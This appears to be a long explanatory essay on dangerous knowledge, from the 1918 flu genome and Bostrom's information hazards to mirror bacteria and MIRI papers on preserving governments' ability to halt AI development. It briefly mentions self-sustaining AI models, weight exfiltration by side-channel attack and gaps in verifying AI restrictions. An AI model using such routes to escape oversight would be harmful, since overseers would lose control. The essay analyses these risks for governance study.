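# Pandora's Box or a Matter of Degree: Whether Dangerous Knowledge Can Be Contained

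## The two views and the terms they use

Dangerous knowledge is true information that people can use to do serious harm, such as the design of a nuclear weapon or the genome of a lethal virus. Physicists, cryptographers, biologists, software engineers and, more recently, AI companies have had to decide what to do with it. Much of their disagreement is about whether people can still reduce the danger after a discovery, or have a real chance to do so only beforehand.

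The publication of the 1918 influenza genome is a useful case. The virus killed some 50 million people, and the original strain then died out. *The Fear of the Known* (2012), an American Scientist column on the dispute over the genome's publication, reports that scientists later pieced the genome together from army pathology samples and the body of an Inupiat woman who had lain in the ice for more than 75 years. In October 2005, Nature published the last three of the virus's eight gene segments, and Science published a companion paper on what the reconstructed virus did to mice. The full sequence went into GenBank, a public online database.

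Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, an opinion piece for the New York Times, called publishing the virus's genome "extremely foolish". Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist, and Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems. They thought the genome was more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, because making a virus requires no plutonium or enriched uranium and a virus could kill tens of millions of people, while a bomb in a city might kill one million. They wanted scientists to publish particular insights, such as the likely effect of a key mutation, but share the exact sequence only with researchers who could give security assurances.

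The people who had approved publication disagreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research* recounts that Michael Leavitt, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, had insisted at the last minute that a new federal advisory board on biosecurity review the Science paper. The board unanimously recommended full publication, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Between publishing and perishing*. Donald Kennedy, the editor of Science, maintained that the journal could and would have published the paper whatever the board decided, because a federal directive favoured publishing all unclassified research. In a statement that the Federation of American Scientists summarises, two senior health officials, Anthony Fauci and Julie Gerberding, called openly sharing such results part of the best defence against dangerous pathogens. They noted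 that the H5N1 bird flu then circulating in Asia had already acquired five of the ten genetic changes that they associated with the spread of the 1918 virus among humans.

By then the sequence was already online. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported that Kurzweil at first demanded immediate steps to take it down. In the opinion piece, he and Joy conceded that this was "a bit like trying to gather the horses back into the barn", but they still thought it worth restricting the next such sequence and building defences against this one. A few months later, Kurzweil Library's *Dangerous Knowledge* (2006), reposted from a nanotechnology site, cited the 1918 genome and questioned whether restriction could work at all, asking whether anyone could shut Pandora's box again.

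Two views of dangerous discoveries lie behind that question. On the **all-or-nothing view**, a dangerous discovery creates its risk at once and for good, so trying to contain it afterwards is futile. On the **graded view**, the risk depends on who can use the discovery, how easily, for how long and against what defences. Someone who holds the graded view can agree that the 1918 genome will stay public forever and still want to know how many laboratories could rebuild the virus and how well vaccines would work against it. Most people in the 2005 dispute argued in graded terms but reached opposite conclusions. Fauci and Gerberding thought the gains for defence were large, while Kurzweil and Joy thought the gains for an attacker were larger.

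### What the Pandora image claims

The Greek poet Hesiod, writing around 700 BC, tells how Zeus sent Pandora, the first woman, to punish humans for Prometheus's theft of fire. She lifted the lid of a large jar (the "box" is a much later mistranslation), and toil, disease and countless other evils flew out among people. Only hope was still inside when the lid closed.

People who invoke the Pandora myth today usually mean that a single, irreversible act has released a danger. The images of the genie out of the bottle and the horses out of the barn have the same meaning. But the myth combines three separate claims: that people cannot erase knowledge once many of them hold it (permanence), that the knowledge will reach everyone (spread), and that harm will follow (harm).

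The claim of permanence plainly holds for the 1918 genome, because anyone could copy the sequence from GenBank, and deleting the entry would not have removed the copies. But the claim depends on the knowledge being widely held, so it may not hold for a result that only six people know and nobody has written up.

Even when knowledge is permanent, its spread is a matter of degree. The American Scientist column concerned both the 1918 genome and a 2012 dispute over experiments that made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets. Its author favoured publication in both cases and thought it unlikely that anyone could contain the ferret results, which colleagues had already discussed at conferences and by email, but granted that blocking the papers would have slowed the information's spread. If a finding reaches two hundred specialists this year and the general public ten years later, it has still spread,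 but the danger in the meantime is smaller than if everyone had received it at once.

The same columnist judged that the 1918 strain would probably not cause a worldwide pandemic if someone released it today. Most people have been exposed to related strains and have some immunity, manufacturers supply nearly 450 million doses of flu vaccine a year, and antibiotics can treat the secondary infections that killed many of the victims in 1918. This is one writer's assessment, and it covers only the original strain, not one modified by an attacker. Kurzweil and Joy expected far worse. Both estimates start from the same published sequence but differ over the state of the population and its medicine, which can improve or deteriorate while the knowledge stays the same.

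A defender of the all-or-nothing view can reply that if a discovery is destructive enough and easy enough to use, it takes only one malicious user, so it hardly matters whether a thousand people have it or a million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where one ball might destroy the civilisation that draws it. Whether any real discovery has come close to this is an empirical question that can't be settled with the Pandora image.

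### Information hazards

The usual technical term in this debate, **information hazard**, also comes from Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out false information, whose dangers are more obvious, and did not try to estimate how common information hazards are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information outweigh the risk.

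Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, an explainer for readers concerned with large-scale risks, says that an information hazard is a risk of harm, though people often misread the term as implying certain harm. A paper on a technology that looks dangerous can create an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The explainer adds that the most worrying information hazards mainly threaten people other than the one who learns the information, and most of those people will never see it. People often apply the term only to facts that hurt whoever learns them, such as film spoilers.

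Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by the form in which information travels. Three of his types matter most here:

- A **data hazard** comes from specific data. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea, without the details. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. A demonstration has a similar effect: once one country has exploded a nuclear bomb, every other country knows that the thing is possible, and an attempt to copy it is more likely to succeed.
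- An **attention hazard** comes from pointing at information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a great many methods to choose from and must search for a good one. If a government talks constantly about its fear of viral attack, it shortens that search.

Trying to keep information secret can itself create an attention hazard. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

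The 1918 case contains all three kinds of hazard. The sequence in GenBank was a data hazard. The news that a laboratory had rebuilt an extinct pandemic virus was an idea hazard, and would have been one even if the researchers had withheld the sequence. When Kurzweil and Joy told the readers of a national newspaper that the genome was a weapon design, they added an attention hazard, although they meant to warn people. Their proposal to publish the insights but withhold the exact sequence would have dealt with the data hazard and left most of the idea hazard in place, because bans and vetting work best on data.

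### Information and capability

Information is only part of what a person needs to do harm. A **capability**, the practical ability to produce an effect, also requires materials, organisation and skill, including the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice and never fully write down.

Kurzweil and Joy's comparison with the atomic bomb depends on this difference. A bomb design is of little use without fissile material, which is scarce and guarded by governments. A virus has no equivalent bottleneck, so Kurzweil and Joy concluded that anyone with the sequence was already a good part of the way to the weapon. They described synthesis from scratch as difficult but far from impossible. The American Scientist column emphasized that scientists had always seen reconstructing the 1918 virus as a daunting task that required considerable expertise. Both sides agreed on what the public now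 knew but disagreed about how hard it would be to use.

That distance can shrink. Bostrom pointed to the steady improvement of DNA synthesis machines and the spread of biotechnological skill and equipment, at a time when the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 flu were already public. Permanence matters most to the graded view in such cases. A board that approves publication because only a few expert laboratories could misuse a sequence is judging present risk, but the sequence will still be public when many more laboratories can use it, and nobody will be able to reverse the decision then.

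### Prevention, containment, delay and defence

People who say dangerous knowledge "cannot be stopped" may have any of four aims in mind, and a measure that fails at one may succeed at another.

**Prevention** keeps a discovery from happening. A funding agency would have been attempting prevention if it had refused to pay for the recovery of the 1918 genome. Bostrom's military example is that the United States might choose not to push ahead with electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies so heavily on electronics that it would lose most if its rivals copied them.

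**Containment** is any measure taken after a discovery to limit who holds the knowledge or the capability. One example was the plan to share the flu genome only with vetted scientists.

**Delay** means postponing when others obtain the knowledge or capability. In practice, containment often amounts to delay. If the researchers had kept the 1918 flu sequence secret, another team with access to preserved tissue could eventually have repeated the work, so secrecy might only have delayed others by some years. The value of a delay depends on how people use the time.

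**Defence** reduces the damage that someone can do with knowledge, without restricting the knowledge itself. Kurzweil and Joy called for a new Manhattan Project, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, to develop defences against natural and engineered viruses. The American Scientist columnist disagreed with them about publication but also wanted more effort on defence, through worldwide monitoring for new strains.

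Critics of containment tend to judge it by whether it prevents a leak, so any eventual leak counts as failure. But if a secret lasts five years and a vaccine takes four, the secrecy has delayed the leak long enough for the vaccine to be ready. The aims can also conflict, because vaccine researchers need information about the virus, and every rule that keeps its sequence from attackers also keeps it from some researchers. Fauci and Gerberding made essentially this case for openness.

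### Opposite policies from the same view

The all-or-nothing view is compatible with two policies. If containment always fails, a society can either prevent a discovery or live with the result, and the choice depends on whether it thinks prevention is possible.

Those who think so want to forbid the research. Joy took this position in an essay for Wired five years before the flu dispute. Bostrom cites the essay as a well-known call for scientists to give up certain lines of work in artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology. Those who think that stopping is impossible tend to favour doing the research and publishing it, because they expect somebody else to make the discovery anyway. An essay abstract posted on Nanotechnology Now argues for research on the grounds that nobody can tell beforehand which basic research will prove dangerous, so regulators do not know what to regulate,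 and that restrictions would leave society ignorant and unprepared for whatever less responsible people develop.

Both policies have the same weak point. A ban works only if every capable group in every country observes it, and the all-or-nothing view allows no second line of defence if one group does not. The argument for publishing is that releasing the knowledge now does no harm because someone will find it eventually, but this ignores the time in between. Joy seems to have moved away from a pure version of the all-or-nothing view. By 2005 he was asking for vetted access and better defences for knowledge that already existed, which make sense only if the danger comes in degrees.

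Some reasons to publish also apply even if dangerous knowledge can be contained. Bostrom suggests that the strongest argument for uncompromising openness may rest on an information hazard, the risk that scientists' valuable but fragile habits of truthful reporting will decay once they start to allow themselves convenient exceptions.

The futurist Jamais Cascio made an early attempt at a middle position in March 2006. He was dissatisfied with the precautionary principle of holding a technology back until there is good evidence that it is safe, and with Max More's rival defence of the freedom to innovate in *The Proactionary Principle*. Under Cascio's **reversibility principle**, decision-makers who face uncertain but possibly serious harms should strongly favour options they can reverse. They should base their fears on science, allow for unintended uses, count the benefits lost by waiting,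 and revisit the decision as evidence comes in. His main example was genetically modified organisms, which he wanted engineers to design so that people could remove them from the environment if problems appeared.

Cascio admitted that reversal might not always be possible and that people might not foresee outcomes well enough to plan for it. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a sympathetic blog post that quotes him at length, raised harder objections. It argued that companies do not readily abandon profitable products, black markets grow up around banned ones, and armed forces never give up a weapon once they have it, because "some things just can't be un-invented". The claim about armed forces goes too far. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and South Africa dismantled its small nuclear arsenal around 1990. Both countries gave up the capability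 but still knew how the weapons worked.

For published knowledge, the principle is most useful before the decision to release. A journal can share a sequence with vetted researchers first and publish it in full later, but it cannot restrict access again after publishing in full. This favours starting with the narrower release whenever the danger is uncertain. But waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if a pandemic arrives while most vaccine researchers still lack the sequence.

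## The case for treating dangerous inventions as all-or-nothing

Bostrom makes the most developed argument for the all-or-nothing view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, since people have never been especially careful about what they invent. If the urn contains a black ball, people who keep drawing will eventually pull it out, and they won't be able to put it back because a technology can't be un-invented.

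That sentence restates the Pandora image's claim that inventions are permanent. But permanence alone doesn't make an invention dangerous, since vaccines can't be un-invented either. Bostrom uses an alternative history to argue that a permanent invention could lead to disaster.

### If atomic bombs had been easy to make

In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes both reactors and bombs possible. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

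In this version, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but staying silent is not enough, because other physicists will have the same idea. If he asks them to stop publishing without explaining why, few will listen, and if he explains, he spreads the secret. If he persuades the US government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, the government can't give its reasons in public. Physics students who have lost their field will speculate about the danger, and some will work it out. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret on principle, spies may carry it abroad, and foreign scientists may find it on their own.

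The government could restrict the materials instead, but metal, glass and batteries are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In his milder scenario, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance, and the police may execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the harsher one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. Even then, people would remember how the bomb worked, and the danger would return as soon as someone relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity.

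The story differs from real history only in how hard physics makes it to build a nuclear bomb. Nobody chose that fact, and Szilard could not have known it on his walk. Because the bombs turned out to be hard to make, only nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one.

### The argument step by step

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the **semi-anarchic default condition**. Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

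1. The urn contains at least one black ball.
2. If research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.
3. Once somebody has drawn it, nobody can put it back.
4. The world is in the semi-anarchic default condition and will stay there unless people make an extraordinary effort to leave it.
5. In that condition, a black ball makes devastation extremely likely.

Bostrom regards the first premise as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

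Optimists point to the historical record, but it offers limited reassurance. Suppose people have made 500 million inventions and discoveries, and each carried the same small, independent chance of being a black ball. If that chance had been higher than about 1 in 720 million, there would more likely than not have been a black ball already. But even at that rate, a civilisation that made a billion inventions a year would have only a one-in-four chance of surviving each year. The assumption of equal and independent chances is also doubtful, because a new way of altering pathogens is riskier than the average invention, and a protective invention such as a vaccine can make later ones less dangerous.

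The second premise is close to the **technological completion conjecture**, which Bostrom had put forward in earlier work. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This is hard to test because nobody can count the possible technologies that are never developed. The conjecture also doesn't cover when technologies will arrive or in what order. Bostrom points out that timing and order matter even if every possible technology will be developed, because a defence is worth much more if it arrives before the weapon than after it.

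The semi-anarchic default condition in the fourth premise has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
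- **Diverse motivations.** The world contains a great many actors with a wide range of human motives. Many of them pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts more than a decade. Today, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of the world's population, that is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression shrank the world economy by no more than about 15 per cent, and output had largely recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to identify disasters bad enough to justify drastic changes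 to policing and world politics. He thought that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if that were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

### Who has to act for disaster to follow

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by whose actions lead to devastation:

- **Type 1 ("easy nukes").** A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that people in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilisation with it.
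- **Type 2a ("safe first strike").** A few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. His example is a Cold War in which each side could have destroyed the other's missiles and submarines in a surprise attack, so that whoever waited would lose everything.
- **Type 2b ("worse global warming").** Very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation. Climate change would have been such a case if the planet had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide.
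- **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets").** A technology carries a hidden risk, so that careful, well-meaning people destroy civilisation by accident. The name comes from a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. A real miscalculation shows how a risk might stay hidden. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

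Only Type 1 depends on malicious users, and only some Type 1 cases could be caused by a single user. If a pathogen released at a single point could kill billions, one person or small team would be enough. An easy atomic bomb would destroy only one city, so devastating civilisation would require people to set off bombs in several hundred cities, though they would not need to coordinate or even know of each other. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

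Type 0 requires no malice. In Type 2a, a single government might launch the decisive strike, but its leaders could be ordinary people who fear being attacked first. Keeping information away from terrorists does not address either danger.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk of Type 1 devastation by only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future weapon will be. It might let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats each of these as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing users prevents devastation only if the number needed to cause it falls between the old total and the new one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, the chance of this is 5 to 10 per cent.

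This is a good argument against modest measures, but the same arithmetic supports large ones. The danger depends on how many people are both willing and able to use the weapon. A barrier that cuts the number of able people by a factor of 1,000 covers three orders of magnitude, at least half of the range in this example. A requirement for rare materials or years of specialist training could easily make that much difference. A barrier has to be perfect only when one person who gets past it can do all the damage.

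### What a black ball would have to be like

The all-or-nothing view is therefore right about a malicious-use technology only if three conditions hold at once. Many people must be able to use the technology with skills and materials they can easily get. One use, or a number of separate uses by people acting alone, must be enough to reach the level of devastation. Finally, it must be impossible to put an affordable defence in place before someone uses the technology.

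Known technologies tend to lack at least one of these properties. Nuclear weapons are decisive and extremely hard to defend against, but the fissile material they need makes them expensive. Many software flaws are cheap to exploit, but no single attack has come close to devastating civilisation, and the software's makers can usually fix them. The 1918 flu virus is harder to classify, because the two sides in the dispute over its genome disagreed about how hard it is to make and how strong present-day defences are.

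Ease of use and destructiveness can also make up for each other. Bostrom compares two technologies that each take a semi-skilled team of five a year to use. If the product is one bulky atomic bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a civilisational vulnerability. If the product is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, the knowledge is no more permanent, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

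Bostrom does not hold the all-or-nothing view about inventions in general. His grey balls come in various shades, and he says a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous technology and closes when protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to make the weapon. He also allows that a black ball might be difficult to use at first. For several years, perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory could manage it, and screening the staff of those laboratories would reduce the risk. This would be a form of containment after the discovery, and it would work because the danger had not yet reached its full size. But he denies that such measures can be relied on against every possible invention.

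### Watching everyone

If a civilisation can't count on drawing only white and grey balls, it needs some way to survive a black one. Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology, which would require nearly all inventive activity in the world to stop and would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy can at best delay the danger, since others can rediscover the information, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying. He concludes that only two changes would provide general protection: policing so effective that it stops almost any individual or small group before they act, and a global authority strong enough to make states cooperate.

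To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

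The global authority would handle cases that domestic policing can't, such as the safe first strike, by forbidding every state to use the technology and sending inspectors to check compliance. It would also compel states to police their own citizens if they refused to do so.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build these institutions after a black ball appears. A popular blogger might explain how to turn last week's scientific paper into a weapon of mass destruction, which would leave hours or days to respond, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. History also gives little reason to expect governments to act quickly once a danger is plain. The superpowers lived with an acknowledged risk of nuclear annihilation for decades and agreed on only limited disarmament. Bostrom's position comes closest to the all-or-nothing view here, because it requires the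 protection to exist before the discovery does.

Bostrom concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He explicitly declines to judge whether it outweighs the other reasons, though critics sometimes attack him as if he had recommended the Panopticon outright. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide, and that a world government in the wrong hands might end political progress permanently.

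### Objections to the remedy

Some critics argue that a world government that watched everyone would itself be a catastrophic risk. Governments have killed millions of their own citizens. A world government would have to suppress dissent to stay in power, and any faction that captured it would control all of humanity, with no rival state to resist it or take in refugees. The government would also have reasons to develop dangerous weapons. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state broke away.

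A government with the power to solve a problem also may still not solve it. Many states could end wasteful farm subsidies tomorrow, but they keep them because small, organised groups benefit. A world government would face the same pressures from larger groups, and voters would have even less influence over it. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) also warned against relying too heavily on governance. He doubted that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable to something like easy-to-make nuclear weapons. If he is right, the world would be giving up a lot for protection against a danger that may not be growing.

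Bostrom's partial reply is that designers could require several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in a panic. Other defenders of his argument add that strong global rules for one technology don't require a world government, and that unusually close surveillance might be needed only during a dangerous transitional period. Critics answer that governments rarely give up such powers. The critics have the better case here, because neither Bostrom nor his defenders describe an institution that has held this much power and reliably handed it back.

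Their objection is much weaker against narrower measures. Bostrom suggests, for instance, that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so customers would not own the machines. He also suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. These measures would somewhat reduce privacy and convenience but wouldn't put everyone under surveillance. He warns that they protect only against some black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

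### Can defences keep up?

Other critics would respond to the danger by speeding up progress. A world threatened by engineered viruses could protect itself with cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems, without surveillance. If every dangerous invention has another that neutralises it, the only danger is that they arrive in the wrong order. Developing many inventions at once makes it more likely that a weapon and its antidote arrive together. If the antidote comes later, faster research shortens the wait. For example, if a weapon would arrive in ten years and its antidote in thirty, doubling the pace of all research would cut the dangerous period from twenty years to ten.

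The weakness of this argument is that a defence has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Faster research doesn't necessarily speed up manufacturing, clinical trials or the growth of public trust. It also means the weapon arrives sooner, which leaves less time to build institutions that might help. In the critics' favour, far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and they have far more money. The outcome then depends on the relative costs of attack and defence. A fifty-cent mask may be a good defence against a virus that costs an attacker five dollars per infection, but a thousand-dollar treatment is not.

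A defender of the hypothesis can also reply that a black ball is by definition a technology that devastates civilisation by default, so a technology that masks and vaccines are enough to counter is only a grey ball. This is correct, but it makes the hypothesis less informative about any actual invention, because people often can't tell whether a technology has an affordable defence until they have studied it closely.

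Bostrom's proposal for steering research avoids some of this difficulty. Under his principle of **differential technological development**, people slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. The principle makes no sense if every ball comes as a complete surprise, so he gives the balls in his metaphor different textures, which offer some clue to a ball's colour before anyone pulls it out. For example, he suggests avoiding work on laser isotope separation, which could make it cheaper to enrich uranium, and improving the monitoring of disease outbreaks.

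Texture is a better guide to what an invention will do soon than to what it will make possible in fifty years. No one could have expected scientists to stop early work on quantum mechanics because it would one day help people build nuclear weapons. Prevention is therefore most likely to work when scientists can describe the dangerous product in advance and most of the work remains to be done.

### Stopping before the discovery: mirror life

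Mirror life comes close to meeting those conditions. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which interest drug developers because the body breaks them down slowly.

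In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise and attack microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade many of the defences of humans, other animals and plants. The viruses that infect bacteria would probably be unable to infect it, which could help it spread through the environment. Some of the scientists had themselves worked towards mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. They thought the capability was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments.

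According to the scientists, a mirror bacterium could be decisive and very hard to defend against. Prevention is practical because building one would take many years and a great deal of money, so the project depends on funders, who can turn it down. Researchers would also lose relatively little by giving it up, because they can continue to work on mirror-image drugs without building a living mirror cell.

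The scientists inferred the danger from what is known about immunity and ecology, because testing it directly would require the organism they want nobody to make. Their warning also creates an idea hazard, because anyone looking for a biological weapon could learn from it that this one might be worth the effort. But the hint is of little use to a terrorist while the weapon is still a decade of expensive research away, and without the warning, scientists might have built the organism with good intentions. The warning is therefore easier to justify than publishing a finished method would be.

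### Keeping the option to restrain AI

AI development is harder to prevent because companies have already invested heavily in the research that a government might want to stop. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper recommends measures that would keep a halt possible, but it doesn't argue that governments should halt development now.

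Training a leading AI model, which means producing it by running enormous computations on data, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. Running the finished model, called inference, takes only a single cluster of a few chips. A government can plausibly find and monitor the large data centres that training requires, but finding every small cluster that could run a stolen or published model would be far harder. Barnett concludes that restraint has to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

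He considers an arrangement in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. They would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each state would let others verify its compliance. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous.

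Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose this option and judges whether each could be reversed. He rates four as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. He considers the remaining five almost impossible to reverse: continued improvements in algorithms, entirely new approaches to AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can keep itself running without human help. Estimates suggest that improvements in algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

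Developing such a model would be hard to reverse even if its owner wanted to destroy it. A trained model is a set of numerical parameters, or weights, that anyone with access can copy like any other file. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training spreads copies across many chips, and developers save numerous intermediate versions. Tamper-proof records would help, but someone might still extract the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers data from physical signals such as a chip's power consumption. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider. A government could therefore delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

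On the graded view, unverifiable deletion may still be worthwhile because it can reduce the number of people who hold the model. The political weakness is that if two rival states each suspect the other of having kept a copy, both have a reason to keep their own and continue developing it, even if the suspicion is false.

The logic of this argument is clearer than its scope. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, give substantial help in developing another model that could, or be modified to do either. This definition includes systems that look harmless when they first appear. He admits that nobody knows how to identify the point of no return in advance, and infers that governments should act early. A sceptic could accept the same premise and reply that a government can't decide how much restraint is justified without knowing whether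 that point is one year away or thirty. Barnett's inference seems stronger for the measures he recommends, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, because he expects them to cost relatively little and they would be useful for other kinds of regulation. The case for an actual halt would need to answer the sceptic's objection.

The means to enforce a halt are also incomplete. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technical readiness of 35 measures. They saw no technological obstacle to 15 of them, including tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres. Another 12 needed significant work, and 8 had no functional prototype, including chips that securely report their own location. The simplest plan they considered was a moratorium on producing new AI chips. Rival states could verify it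 fairly easily because chip factories are few, large and fragile, but it would not affect existing chips.

### Would someone else do it anyway?

Bostrom thinks the common argument against restraint, that it only hands the discovery to others, overlooks timing. If a scientist's work doesn't make a discovery arrive sooner, it is a waste of money, and she should stop for that reason. If it does, she is bringing the danger closer. Even a month can matter when a technology poses a serious risk every month until defences are ready.

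This is a better answer to an individual scientist than to a government, which may care less about when a weapon arrives than about who has it first. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom imagines that they had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that settling the matter would take ten more years. They would have badly wanted to wait, but might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A race can be a sincere reason to begin dangerous work, but the work tends to continue even after that reason is gone, as the real project did after Germany's defeat.

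Restraint can also favour the wrong people. If an international body banned laser isotope separation, companies that wanted cheaper fuel for power stations would obey, while a government that wanted bombs would be the most likely to ignore the ban. Restraint by the leaders in a field slows rule-breakers who mostly copy them, but not those who can do the work themselves.

Barnett accepts that a state that slowed its AI development alone would risk falling behind, so his proposal depends on states being able to check on one another. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But AI research is harder to detect than missiles. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.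 Researchers had developed about half of those advances with less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Secret research is less productive than this suggests, for two reasons. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to confirm an improvement, which makes them easier to detect. The number of people who can advance the most capable systems is also limited, perhaps to tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. If governments made such research a crime, he expects the total effort to fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Even if he is right, improvements would still accumulate, though more slowly, and limiting human researchers would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

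All three of these AI papers come from MIRI, whose researchers have also drafted an international agreement to stop the development of AI systems far more capable than humans, so the papers provide little independent support for one another. They do acknowledge how intrusive enforcement would be. Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, full-time auditors inside AI companies, lie detectors and sting operations. This is the kind of surveillance Bostrom imagined, but applied to thousands of specialists instead of the whole population. Some of these measures have precedents in arms control, but states don't always use the powers that treaties give them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

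## How risk varies with users, time and defences

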